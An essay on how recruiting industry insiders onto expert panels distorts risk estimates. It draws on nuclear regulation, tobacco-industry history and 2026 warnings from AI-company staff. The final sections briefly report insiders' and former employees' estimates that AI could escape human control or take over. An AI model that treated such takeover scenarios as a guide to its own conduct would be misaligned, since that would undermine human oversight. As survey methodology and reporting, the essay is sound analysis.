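# How recruiting experts from the industry under assessment affects risk estimates

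## What an expert panel is meant to represent, and how recruitment can distort it

Estimates of a technology's dangers often come from the judgement of experts, many of whom work for the companies that make or operate it. How an organiser recruits them can change the estimate. This is a long-standing problem in tobacco, chemicals, banking and nuclear power, and it now also affects artificial intelligence (AI), where many of the people who understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them.

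Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. An insider is a current employee of an organisation whose products or conduct are being assessed. The term excludes former employees, who may hold quite different views.

### Why assessors turn to experts, and to insiders

An insurer can check a model of flood damage against flood records (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Major accidents in complex industries happen too rarely for that, and Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe expert judgement in such cases as "most necessary, but also most questionable". AI is a more extreme case. The paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that AI catastrophes have not happened and that records of near misses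 are thin, so nobody can yet test an AI risk model against outcomes. Standard tests of AI systems show whether a capability exists, but not how probable or how damaging its use would be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore uses expert estimates to turn test results into risk figures, and cites nuclear power as an industry that does the same.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used expert elicitation to estimate how often a reactor might lose its coolant and how often human error occurs. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) treats the method as a fallback when data are sparse or do not apply, and recommends that staff collect data instead when they can.

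Panels include industry insiders partly because much of the knowledge about how a plant or a model behaves comes from running one. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that meaningful estimates need people who understand both AI development and a hazard such as cyberattack, and that such people are rare. Excluding everyone the industry employs may therefore leave few experts to ask. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has not tried to exclude them. Those it thanks for taking part in or supporting its pilot elicitations include an employee of Constellation Energy, a power company, and one from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body.

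### Populations, lists and replies

Suppose a school wants to know what parents think of its lunches. The target population is the group whose views the survey should represent, here the parents in all 400 families. The sampling frame is the list the school uses to invite people. If that is an email list of 300 families, the other 100 have no chance to answer. If 90 of the 300 reply, the response rate is 30%.

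A 30% response rate does no harm if the 90 parents who reply are a fair cross-section. But parents whose children come home complaining may be keener to reply than contented ones. This would cause non-response bias, the error that arises when people who don't reply differ from those who do. The school might then ask the 90 to suggest other parents, a method called snowball sampling. This will reach some families missing from the email list, but it will also tend to reach friends of people who have already replied, because of homophily, the tendency of people to know, and so to recommend, others like themselves.

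An expert panel is a sample from a population that is hard to define, since nobody keeps a register of people qualified to judge reactor pipes or AI misuse. The NRC wants the panel to be an adequate sample of the technical community and to represent "the center, body, and range of the technical community's views", meaning the typical opinion, the bulk of opinion around it and the outlying positions. Panels are usually very small. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, report practitioners' advice to include at least six experts and to expect diminishing returns beyond twelve. In an equally weighted panel of twelve, each expert's estimate has more than 8% of the weight in the average.

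The organiser also has to decide who belongs to the community. Insiders may be a small minority of the people who have published on a risk, but most of those with hands-on experience of the system. Under the second definition, a panel made up mostly of insiders would be representative. The organiser should therefore settle the definition before sending any invitations, because whether a panel has too many insiders depends on it.

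### Where a panel drifts

The range of opinion among industry experts can become skewed years before anyone draws up a list of panel members. Some people who think a technology is intolerably dangerous refuse to work on it, while others with the same fear take jobs in the hope of making it safer. Later, some employees resign because they are worried, and others because they are bored or better paid elsewhere. These choices can push the average opinion inside a company either way, and even a perfect random sample of current staff will reflect their effects.

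For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists to say what frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable general models, ought to do about safety. They chose sectors, then organisations, then individuals, and they acknowledge that the list probably favoured experts they already knew. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used estimates from a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts, meaning people the researchers could readily reach. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates for a single model of a ransomware attack. Nine other experts might have given different figures, and a sample that small offers little way to check.

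Organisers can recruit through several channels to depend less on any one circle of acquaintances. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in 37 countries, recruited through the researchers' own database, participants' nominations, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. This does not produce a random sample, because people tend to nominate others like themselves and a public form attracts motivated people. Knol and colleagues describe a more formal procedure, used for a panel on air pollution. The organisers searched systematically for people who had written at least two peer-reviewed papers, asked them to nominate experts, and invited those with the most nominations, with a limit of one per organisation. The limit stops a single employer from dominating the panel, but six people from six firms in the same industry would still satisfy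 it.

The experts who answer a survey can differ sharply in makeup from those invited. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts and received 76 replies. They call the 303 their target population, though a list of invitees is strictly a sampling frame. Industry experts made up 17.2% of the list but only 7.9% of the replies. That is about 52 invitations and 6 replies, a response rate of about 12%, compared with roughly 27% in academia and 29% in the non-profit sector. The researchers suspected, without confidence, that the low industry response had made the answers more cautious. However, their questions were about safety measures, not the probability of harm.

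Recruitment does not always leave industry underrepresented. Of the 51 people who answered Schuett and colleagues' survey, a response rate of 55.4%, 25 worked at AI companies. This mix probably affected the results, because company staff agreed with the proposed safety practices more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. The size of that gap is uncertain because the comparison included only 13 academics. People outside the industry can also be hard to recruit. Knol and colleagues report that researchers studying genetically modified crops had difficulty recruiting regulators for interviews, because the officials were busy and felt uncomfortable criticising another agency's risk assessment.

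An expert who replies may still not say what they think. Knol and colleagues list professional responsibility, legal liability and standing among peers as pressures that can bias an answer. The NRC wants experts to understand that they serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. That instruction is sensible, but experts who follow it still work for those employers and may feel pressure from them.

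### Four reasons for the same gap

When insiders and outsiders give different figures, four quite different things may have happened.

A selection effect is a difference that arises from who joined, stayed, was invited or replied, rather than from anyone changing their mind. The remedy is to recruit the missing people or adjust statistically for their absence. If the worried employees have all resigned, for example, the organiser needs to recruit former employees, because a larger sample of current staff will not help.

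An influence effect is a change in a person's beliefs caused by working in the industry, through incentives, colleagues or loyalty. Better sampling of insiders cannot remove this effect, because all of them have worked in the industry. The panel needs members who have not, or whose ties to it are weaker. The NRC wants experts free of conflicts of interest "to the extent practical" and wants any potential conflicts disclosed at the start. Disclosure lets readers discount an expert's opinion but does not change the opinion itself.

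Insiders' estimates may differ from outsiders' because insiders have seen evidence that outsiders have not, such as unpublished test results or internal incident reports. Removing insiders would then lose the best evidence available. It is better to share that evidence with the whole panel, and the NRC's guidance requires that every expert receive all the inputs. Sharing also helps to diagnose the difference, since if the estimates converge once everyone has read the same documents, the cause was probably a gap in information. This test is only rough because, as Rae and Alexander observe, experts cannot always put into words what they know. They also doubt that inside knowledge helps much with the rarest events, because every form of expertise is weakest where relevant history is scarce and the causes are poorly understood.

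The remaining possibility is a reporting effect, a gap between what people believe and what they are willing to say. Recruiting new experts or sharing documents will not close this gap. Anonymity may, so Schuett and colleagues collected names and answers in separate questionnaires. But anonymity helps only with respondents who fear a reaction. For those who want to steer the result, Knol and colleagues suggest asking for a careful argument behind each judgement.

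These effects can act at the same time and push estimates in opposite directions. A company's staff might be unusually worried when they join, grow calmer among calm colleagues, learn something alarming from a test, and then understate their concern. The organiser sees only a single estimate that combines all these effects.

### A worked example

Imagine a field of 1,000 experts, each of whom gives a probability that some technology will cause a disaster. Of these, 100 are insiders, whose estimates average 2%. The other 900 average 10%. The mean for the whole field is

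(100 × 2% + 900 × 10%) ÷ 1,000 = 9.2%.

Now suppose that half the members of a panel are insiders and that each half is typical of its group. The panel's mean is (2% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 6%, which is 3.2 percentage points below the field's, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. Even an organiser who invited all 1,000 experts would get this result if 90 insiders and 90 outsiders replied.

In general, the panel's average differs from the field's by the excess share of insiders multiplied by the difference between insiders' and outsiders' average estimates. Here the excess is 50% − 10% = 40% and the difference is 2% − 10% = −8 points, so the panel's average is 3.2 points below the field's. Panel size doesn't affect this error. A panel of 500 with the same mix would be just as far off, but its smaller margin of error would make the result look more reliable. If insiders and outsiders give the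 same average estimate, recruiting by employer doesn't bias the panel's average, whatever the mix.

The direction of the distortion depends entirely on which group is more worried. The table below shows the panel's mean for the field just described and for one with the averages reversed, where insiders average 10% and everyone else 2%.

| Insiders' share of the panel | Panel mean: insiders 2%, others 10% | Panel mean: insiders 10%, others 2% |
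|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 10%, as in the field | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All | 2.0% | 10.0% |

A half-and-half panel gives 6% in both cases, which is about a third below the field's level of concern in one case and more than double it in the other. Without a breakdown by employer, a reader cannot tell which case applies.

### A representative panel and an accurate one

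This arithmetic doesn't show whether 2% or 10% is nearer the truth. The lopsided panel's mean of 6% is closer than the whole field's 9.2% if the real probability is below 7.6%, the midpoint between them, and further away if it is above. The panel's composition doesn't show which is the case.

Estimating a risk and representing expert opinion about it are separate tasks, and organisers have developed procedures for each. A 2009 report from the US Geological Survey (USGS) describes the difference in its account of earthquake studies. In conventional elicitation, each expert gives a personal judgement of an uncertain quantity. In the earthquake studies, panel members have to set out the range of interpretations that the wider informed community would hold, whatever their own preferences. An insider who disagrees with most of that community can still do this well, provided they report its views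 fairly.

Even a perfectly representative panel can only pass on what its field knows. The NRC cautions that elicitation gathers and weighs existing knowledge and does not necessarily create new knowledge. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* recognises that on some subjects no expert has a basis for an informed prediction. On those subjects, even a panel that accurately reflected expert opinion would be reporting guesses.

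Accuracy is much harder to check than representation. Rae and Alexander compare a risk estimate to a guess at the number of marbles in a jar. The guess is subjective, but the jar holds a definite number, so one guess can be closer than another. For rare disasters, though, nobody can check an estimate against the true risk. Rae and Alexander cite a review by Rowe and Wright of eight studies that compared experts with lay people. The studies showed that the two groups estimated risk differently, but none indicated whose estimates were more accurate.

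## The view that insiders understate danger, and the evidence from tobacco

Many people would nevertheless expect an industry's own experts to judge its products safer than they are, even if those experts are honest. Employees may come to believe sincerely that a dangerous product is safe, and their colleagues may reinforce the belief. People who never shared it may have gone to work elsewhere. All of this would lower insiders' risk estimates, and reluctance to criticise an employer would lower them further.

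Tobacco is the usual example, and it is an unusually good test because lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release many internal documents. Historians can therefore compare what the companies told the public with what their scientists wrote in private.

### How a worker might come to feel safe

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of self-deception among workers in hazardous trades. They drew on cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory about the discomfort people feel after making a choice and giving up the alternatives. According to a summary by the Foundation for Economic Education, workers first accept hazardous jobs because the pay is higher, then persuade themselves that the jobs are not hazardous, and so don't buy safety equipment.

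This can be a good bargain for the worker, as some invented figures show. Suppose an accident has a 5% chance of happening and would cost the worker $20,000. Equipment that prevents it will come on sale later for $600. Buying it saves $1,000 on average, so a worker with accurate beliefs gains $400. Until the equipment arrives, however, that worker has to live with the fear of an accident. If the fear is as bad as losing $700, a worker who denies the danger and never buys the equipment comes out $300 ahead. In general, denial pays when

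F > pL − s,

where F is the cost of fear, p the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and s the price of the equipment.

Denial is therefore most attractive when fear is strong and a mistaken belief does the believer little harm. The second condition fits many people who might sit on a risk panel. A cigarette chemist who underestimates the risk of lung cancer is harmed little if customers get the disease. But a chemist who doesn't smoke also has little to fear, so some other motive, such as guilt or the wish to think well of oneself, has to take the place of fear. That is plausible, but it extends a model about workers' own safety.

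There is also evidence against the strongest form of the model, in which workers convince themselves that there is no danger. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers' perceptions of risk rose with the actual risk in their industry. This finding is consistent with partial denial, though. If every worker believed the risk to be half its true size, perceived risk would still rise with actual risk.

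### How denial can spread through an organisation

Akerlof and Dickens's worker makes the choice alone. The economist Roland Bénabou asked what happens when people share a project and each person's prospects depend on how the others react to bad news. In the model that Bénabou (2013) sets out in *Groupthink*, each member of a group either works on the project or does not. A member's eventual payoff, before the cost of effort, is

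θ[αe + (1 − α)ē],

where θ is the value of the project, e is the member's own effort (0 or 1), ē is the average effort of everyone else, and α is the weight on the member's own effort. Members also feel hope or dread in the meantime as they think about the payoff to come. When bad news arrives, each of them can accept it or put it out of mind.

Suppose α = 0.2 and the news is that θ = −10, which means that further work on the project does damage. A member who accepts the news stops working. If everyone else stops too, the member's expected payoff is zero, and the news is fairly easy to bear. If everyone else ignores the news and keeps working, the member expects 0.8 × (−10) = −8 and can do nothing about it. The others' denial makes the truth more painful, which gives the member a reason to join them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". When colleagues' misplaced optimism instead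 benefits the member, for example because their extra work still adds some value, the bad news is easier to accept and denial tends to limit itself.

In this model, two companies with the same evidence can settle into different beliefs, one realistic and the other deluded. Managers' beliefs also spread to their subordinates when managers affect subordinates' prospects more than the reverse. If the model is right, ten employees of one company may give a panel closer to one opinion than ten, and recruiting another ten would add little.

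The evidence for the individual part of this account is fairly good. Bénabou describes experiments by Eil and Rao, who gave people information about how they ranked against others in intelligence and attractiveness. People adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, but by much closer to the right amount after good news. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, which suggests that people distort news they care about rather than handling all bad news poorly.

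There is less evidence about organisations. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies, official inquiries and some data on behaviour, including a finding that managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely than outsiders to buy homes at the peak of the housing bubble.

One of his examples, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, fits poorly with the idea that beliefs pass down a hierarchy. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and management gave the very low ones. Both groups were insiders, but an organiser who recruited only managers could have got an estimate a thousand times lower than one who recruited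 only engineers.

### Who takes the job and who leaves

Insiders' estimates could also be low without any self-deception. Suppose 1,000 chemists are looking for work. Half think there is a 60% chance that a product causes serious disease and half think the chance is 20%, so the average estimate is 40%. If 200 of the less worried chemists join the manufacturer but only 50 of the more worried ones do, the average inside the company is 28%. If half of the more worried recruits later resign, it falls to about 24%.

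In the 1990s, Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* described a group of disgruntled former tobacco company scientists who had gone public with allegations of deceit. A survey of current staff would have missed them. But they accused the companies of deceiving the public, which is different from sincerely misjudging the risk.

Other scientists who recognised the danger stayed. Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, reviewed 78 scientific papers on smoking and cancer in 1953. He concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. He worked for the company for 35 years and was for a time its director of research and development. One career is not enough to establish how common such views were, but Teague's evidently did not force him out or prevent his promotion.

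### Asking doctors what they smoked

Cigarette companies also sought endorsements from people outside the industry, using methods that encouraged favorable answers. In 1926, 1927 and 1928, the American Tobacco Company sent doctors cartons of its Lucky Strike cigarettes and asked whether they were less irritating to sensitive throats than other cigarettes. The covering letter praised the company's "toasting" process and said that many people had already reported smoking the brand in comfort. In 1930 the company advertised that 20,679 physicians had found Luckies less irritating. Its accountants had certified the number, but an accurate count could not remove any bias from the gift and the leading question.

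From 1946, R.J. Reynolds advertised that more doctors smoked Camels than any other cigarette, citing surveys of 113,597 doctors that it described as independent. Gardner and Brandt showed in *The Doctors' Choice Is America's Choice* (2006) that the company's advertising agency had run the surveys. Agency employees questioned doctors at medical conferences and in their offices, apparently in most cases just after giving them free cartons of Camels.

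A passage from Brandt's later book, reproduced by UNC Libraries, describes an even simpler method. An agency executive handed out free packs at medical conventions, and pollsters then asked the doctors which brand they were carrying. Doctors who had just received Camels could answer truthfully and still give the company the result it wanted.

The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, in *The "More Doctors Smoke Camels" Campaign*, points out that the company did not describe its method, and treats the timing of any free samples as unknown. Gardner and Brandt write only that the gifts appear to have come first. They also disclose that they worked as consultants for the US government in its lawsuit against the industry, which readers should know for the same reason they should know about tobacco funding.

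The advertisements also implied much more than the pollsters had asked. The poll question was about a doctor's choice of brand, and a doctor could prefer Camels while thinking that every cigarette was harmful. Executives at R.J. Reynolds understood the difference and told the agency that its copy must not suggest that doctors recommended Camels or considered them good for health, though readers could still reach that conclusion on their own.

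These doctors did not work for a tobacco company, but most doctors at the time smoked, so many had a personal reason to doubt that cigarettes were dangerous. The later decline in smoking among doctors is hard to reconcile with stubborn denial. In Massachusetts, nearly 52% of physicians reported smoking regularly in 1954, as the evidence on lung cancer was accumulating. Five years later, according to the figures Gardner and Brandt cite, the share was 39%, and the share smoking at least a pack a day had fallen from over 30% to 18%.

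### Reviews of passive smoking

The best-known statistical evidence is a 1998 paper by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California, *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*. They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995, 39 of which concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

| Authors | Reviews finding no harm | All reviews | Share finding no harm |
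|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry affiliations | 29 | 31 | 94% |
| Without such affiliations | 10 | 75 | 13% |

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year of publication and peer-review status. Industry affiliation was the only factor associated with finding no harm. The odds of finding no harm, meaning the number of reviews that found none divided by the number that found some, were about 88 times as high when an author had industry ties (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is very wide because only two of the affiliated reviews found harm, and one or two more would have changed the ratio considerably. At the lower end of the interval, the odds would still be about 16 times as high.

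Readers of the reviews could seldom have taken this into account. About three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for the research, according to *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news report on the findings.

Tobacco companies looked for experts who were likely to agree with them, so the association does not show that their money changed anyone's mind. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of Philip Morris's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok, describes the company's plan to set up regional teams of supposedly independent experts on passive smoking, supervised by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a covert effort by the same company to find European scientists who had no previous connection with tobacco firms and might be willing to testify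 against regulation. Experts whom a company recruits for their existing opinions and experts whom it persuades both appear in the data as affiliated authors with favourable conclusions.

On passive smoking, then, a panel of affiliated authors would have given a badly misleading answer. Researchers have reported a similar association in studies of genetically modified crops. But most of the 31 tobacco-affiliated reviews may reflect whom the companies selected more than how working for them affects a person's judgement.

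### What tobacco scientists believed in private

In January 1954 the major American cigarette manufacturers placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They questioned the research linking smoking with cancer, assured readers that cigarettes were safe and promised to support impartial research. For more than four decades afterwards the companies publicly maintained that nobody had proved smoking harmful. As late as 1998 the chairman of Philip Morris said he didn't know whether anyone died from smoking.

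The industry's scientists often took a different view. In 1956 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds who later became its director of research, was studying compounds in the smoke of Camel cigarettes. Because some of them could cause cancer, he wrote that the company needed a way to remove them almost completely. In his case, inside knowledge made him more concerned, and a panel that excluded him as biased would have lost his judgement and his data.

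In 1958 British tobacco scientists visited the United States and Canada and talked to leading scientists inside and outside the industry. They reported that, with one exception, everyone they had met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. The visit is probably the closest thing to a confidential expert elicitation in the industry's early history, because scientists were talking to professional colleagues with no public audience. But the visitors did not use a random sample or ask for probabilities, and someone who accepts that smoking causes cancer can still underestimate how many people it kills.

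More systematic evidence comes from scientists the industry funded. Under the "Frank Statement", the companies set up a research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which was spending $18 million a year on grants by the early 1990s. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (Cummings, Sciandra et al., 1991) reports a survey of grant recipients. The vast majority believed that smoking is an addiction that causes a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reports that 93% of the scientists surveyed "strongly believe" that smoking causes most lung cancer deaths.

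Non-response could make that agreement look stronger than it was. If only half of the grantees had replied, 93% of replies would establish agreement among only 47% of all grantees. Still, it would be strange if nearly everyone who replied rejected the industry's position while nearly everyone who didn't reply accepted it. A more serious limitation is that the respondents were grant-funded outside scientists, who were under less pressure than company employees. The evidence against smoking was also far stronger by 1991 than in the 1950s.

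The Council could control what its scientists studied without controlling what they believed, which helps to explain how it came to fund so many people who disagreed with its sponsors. Abdalla and Abdalla, drawing on earlier histories, report that the people in charge of funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They favoured basic research on cancer and studies that might shift the blame to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Only about one in six grantees questioned in 1989 said that their research had anything to do with the relationship between smoking and health.

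The companies took more care over the Council's scientific advisers. They chose the original board themselves, and it included nobody known to accept a link between cigarettes and disease. Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, criticised the board for never publicly opposing the industry's position. The public would have heard the companies' denials, but not the opinions of the scientists whose work the Council was paying for.

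The surviving documents may exaggerate the contrast between private belief and public denial. Lawyers suing the industry looked for papers in which employees admitted the danger, and had little reason to publicise those expressing sincere doubt about it. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, maintained that many of its officials in 1953 thought the claims about lung cancer were unsubstantiated and expected science to disprove them. Jacobs was not neutral, but executives who had no scientific training and whose fortunes depended on cigarettes also had the most to gain from sincerely believing they were safe. The documents show that several senior scientists recognised the danger, but they cannot establish what most managers, salespeople or factory workers thought.

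### What confidential questions could have revealed

In 1958, a health official who wanted to know what the tobacco industry believed about lung cancer would have found public statements suggesting that the link to smoking was unproven. Confidential interviews with the companies' research scientists might have produced answers much closer to what the British visitors heard. The failure came more from what the companies said and whom they chose to speak for them than from what their scientists believed. Better elicitation could have exposed much of the gap between the public statements and the scientists' beliefs.

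The Los Angeles Times article *British Paper Details U.S. Anti-Smoking Defense* describes a 1964 visit by two British tobacco researchers, who spent about a month with American cigarette executives. They found that a committee of lawyers from six companies decided the industry's policy on smoking and health, including its research. Executives at the three smallest companies thought the lawyers had too much authority but did not feel powerful or confident enough to object. A lawyer for Philip Morris later said that there was nothing improper about such a committee and that company lawyers worked together all the time.

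The visitors also learned that the president of Liggett & Myers, one of the six, firmly believed that people smoked because of the nicotine. Thirty years later, seven leading tobacco executives swore before Congress that nicotine was not addictive.

The president of Liggett & Myers was speaking to friendly visitors from the same industry, and their report stayed secret for 32 years. A government official could not have expected the same frankness. To come close, the official would have needed to keep scientists' names from their employers as well as from the public. The official would also have needed to reach the scientists without letting company lawyers choose them, because confidentiality would not have made a sample picked by the lawyers representative.

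An executive who sincerely thought cigarettes were safe would have given the same reassuring answer in public and in confidence. Comparing public and confidential answers is therefore a rough way to tell concealment from sincere belief. A large gap between them points to a reporting effect. If insiders are still much less worried than outsiders in confidence, the cause is more likely to be influence, selection or a difference in information.

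### Are technology companies following the same path?

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue that large technology companies now influence academic research on AI much as tobacco companies influenced research on health. They identify four purposes for which the tobacco industry funded universities: to improve its public image, to influence what universities did, to shape the questions scientists asked, and to find sympathetic academics who could be useful to it. They then look for parallels in the technology industry.

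From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser with a current or recent affiliation to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on financial services that featured the heads of AI at four big banks. According to leaked documents, Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Google has also treated funding as a reason for distrust when it suited the company, questioning the work of a campaign group critical of it because a rival, Oracle, had paid for that work.

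Abdalla and Abdalla measured the financial ties by examining the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They looked first for direct research funding, then for any financial connection at any stage of a career, including doctoral fellowships, internships and consulting. Many professors gave too little information to classify, so the table below, calculated from the paper's counts, also shows the share of all professors in each group who had a known connection.

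| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Any connection, where known | Known connection, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI | 58% | 88% | 56% |
| Published on AI ethics | 58% | 97% | 65% |

The 97% is 32 of 33 people and includes connections as slight as an old internship. Another 16 professors who had published on AI ethics were impossible to classify, and if none of them had any connection, the figure would be 65%. Professors who published on ethics were also no more likely to have received direct funding than those who worked on AI generally. This suggests that companies may have been funding AI research in general rather than singling out its critics. Abdalla and Abdalla mention the industry's general interest in AI as a possible confounder.

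Unlike Barnes and Bero, they did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded academics. Their figures show that many academics have been exposed to industry money, but not how much the money has changed their opinions. They believe the money can influence people unintentionally, through repeated contact with a company's way of thinking. That may well be true, but a count of grants cannot demonstrate it. The four universities they studied are also among the richest and best connected, so the percentages probably do not apply to academia in general.

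Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the comparison with tobacco is polarising and imperfect. They do not claim to prove that technology companies intend to manipulate research, because no lawsuit has produced documents comparable to those from the tobacco industry. They note that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that attributing a death to smoking is much easier than showing that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. Academics may also need a company's cooperation to study its systems, so complete separation from the industry would restrict their research more than it restricted research on cigarettes.

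They chose the comparison partly for its emotional force. Early readers in computer science had insisted that peer review would protect their field from bias, and the tobacco example made that claim harder to defend, since medicine had peer review too. The comparison is an effective reply to that argument but much weaker evidence about AI, because a reader's disgust at tobacco companies has no bearing on whether a professor with a Google grant underestimates the risks of AI.

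The comparison is also of limited use for recruiting a risk panel because it concerns academics who take company money. An AI company's own staff are more like Teague and Rodgman, who recognised the danger while their employer denied it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cigarette manufacturers in the 1950s said nothing comparable about their own product, so their history is little help in interpreting such a warning.

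## Two explanations for alarm among AI company staff: believers join, or insiders know more

By 2026 such warnings were coming from ordinary employees as well as chief executives. This is surprising if working in an industry tends to make people complacent about it. One explanation is that the people who wanted to build AI were those who already expected it to become extremely powerful (a selection effect). The other is that staff have seen unreleased models and failed safety measures that outsiders have not (an information effect). Outsiders should probably be more worried if the alarm comes from such evidence, but they learn little from it if the companies simply hired people who were already worried.

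### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI could soon improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

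In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private firms deciding alone to develop such risky systems.

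*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly supported the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This seems to be his impression of colleagues rather than a survey result.

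Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, and its reach was more novel than its argument. More senior people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026).

At a New York City Council hearing on AI on 5 October, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none of them gave a figure. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know", then said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level was acceptable (Izaguirre 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Shane Cahill of Meta had no precise framework to hand, according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. Former employees did give estimates. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and Alex Turner, formerly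 of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

The hearing does not show that people speak freely only after they leave, because the witnesses' jobs and the council's choice of witnesses may also explain the difference. The companies' witnesses were policy staff, whereas the former employees were researchers, all of whom had already criticised the industry or their old employers in public. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, had given a figure a month before the hearing. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Turner left after Google signed a Pentagon contract he opposed, so his departure is weak evidence that fear of a takeover drives people out.

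The witnesses also gave estimates for different events. Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone, and Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years. An organiser who averaged the three figures would not get an estimate for any of these events. The average would also leave out the company representatives, who gave no number and could think the risk is high or low.

### How many employees did not sign

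More than a thousand people signed the July statement, so it looks like much better evidence than a handful of posts and testimonies. But it doesn't show how many employees saw it and decided not to sign.

Andrew Trask attempted a partial estimate of signing rates by dividing each company's signature count on the evening of 28 July by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026).

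| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The overall share of about 4% is hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the statement. If all 26,259 saw it, about 96% declined to sign or never got round to it. If only 2,000 saw it before the count, more than half of them signed. LinkedIn totals presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, many of whom would have had no reason to think the statement was meant for them. Mowshowitz noted that the best-known staff signed at a much higher rate than 4%, which may reflect greater concern or the organisers' effort to reach them. More people signed after the count, and Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures by early August.

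Anthropic employed 21% of the three companies' staff but accounted for half of their signatures. An organiser who recruited a panel from the list of signatories would therefore over-represent Anthropic, whatever the views of the wider workforce.

Signing probably had little downside for most people, since Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in a launch-day copy of the list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. They may have feared their employers or wanted to avoid publicity.

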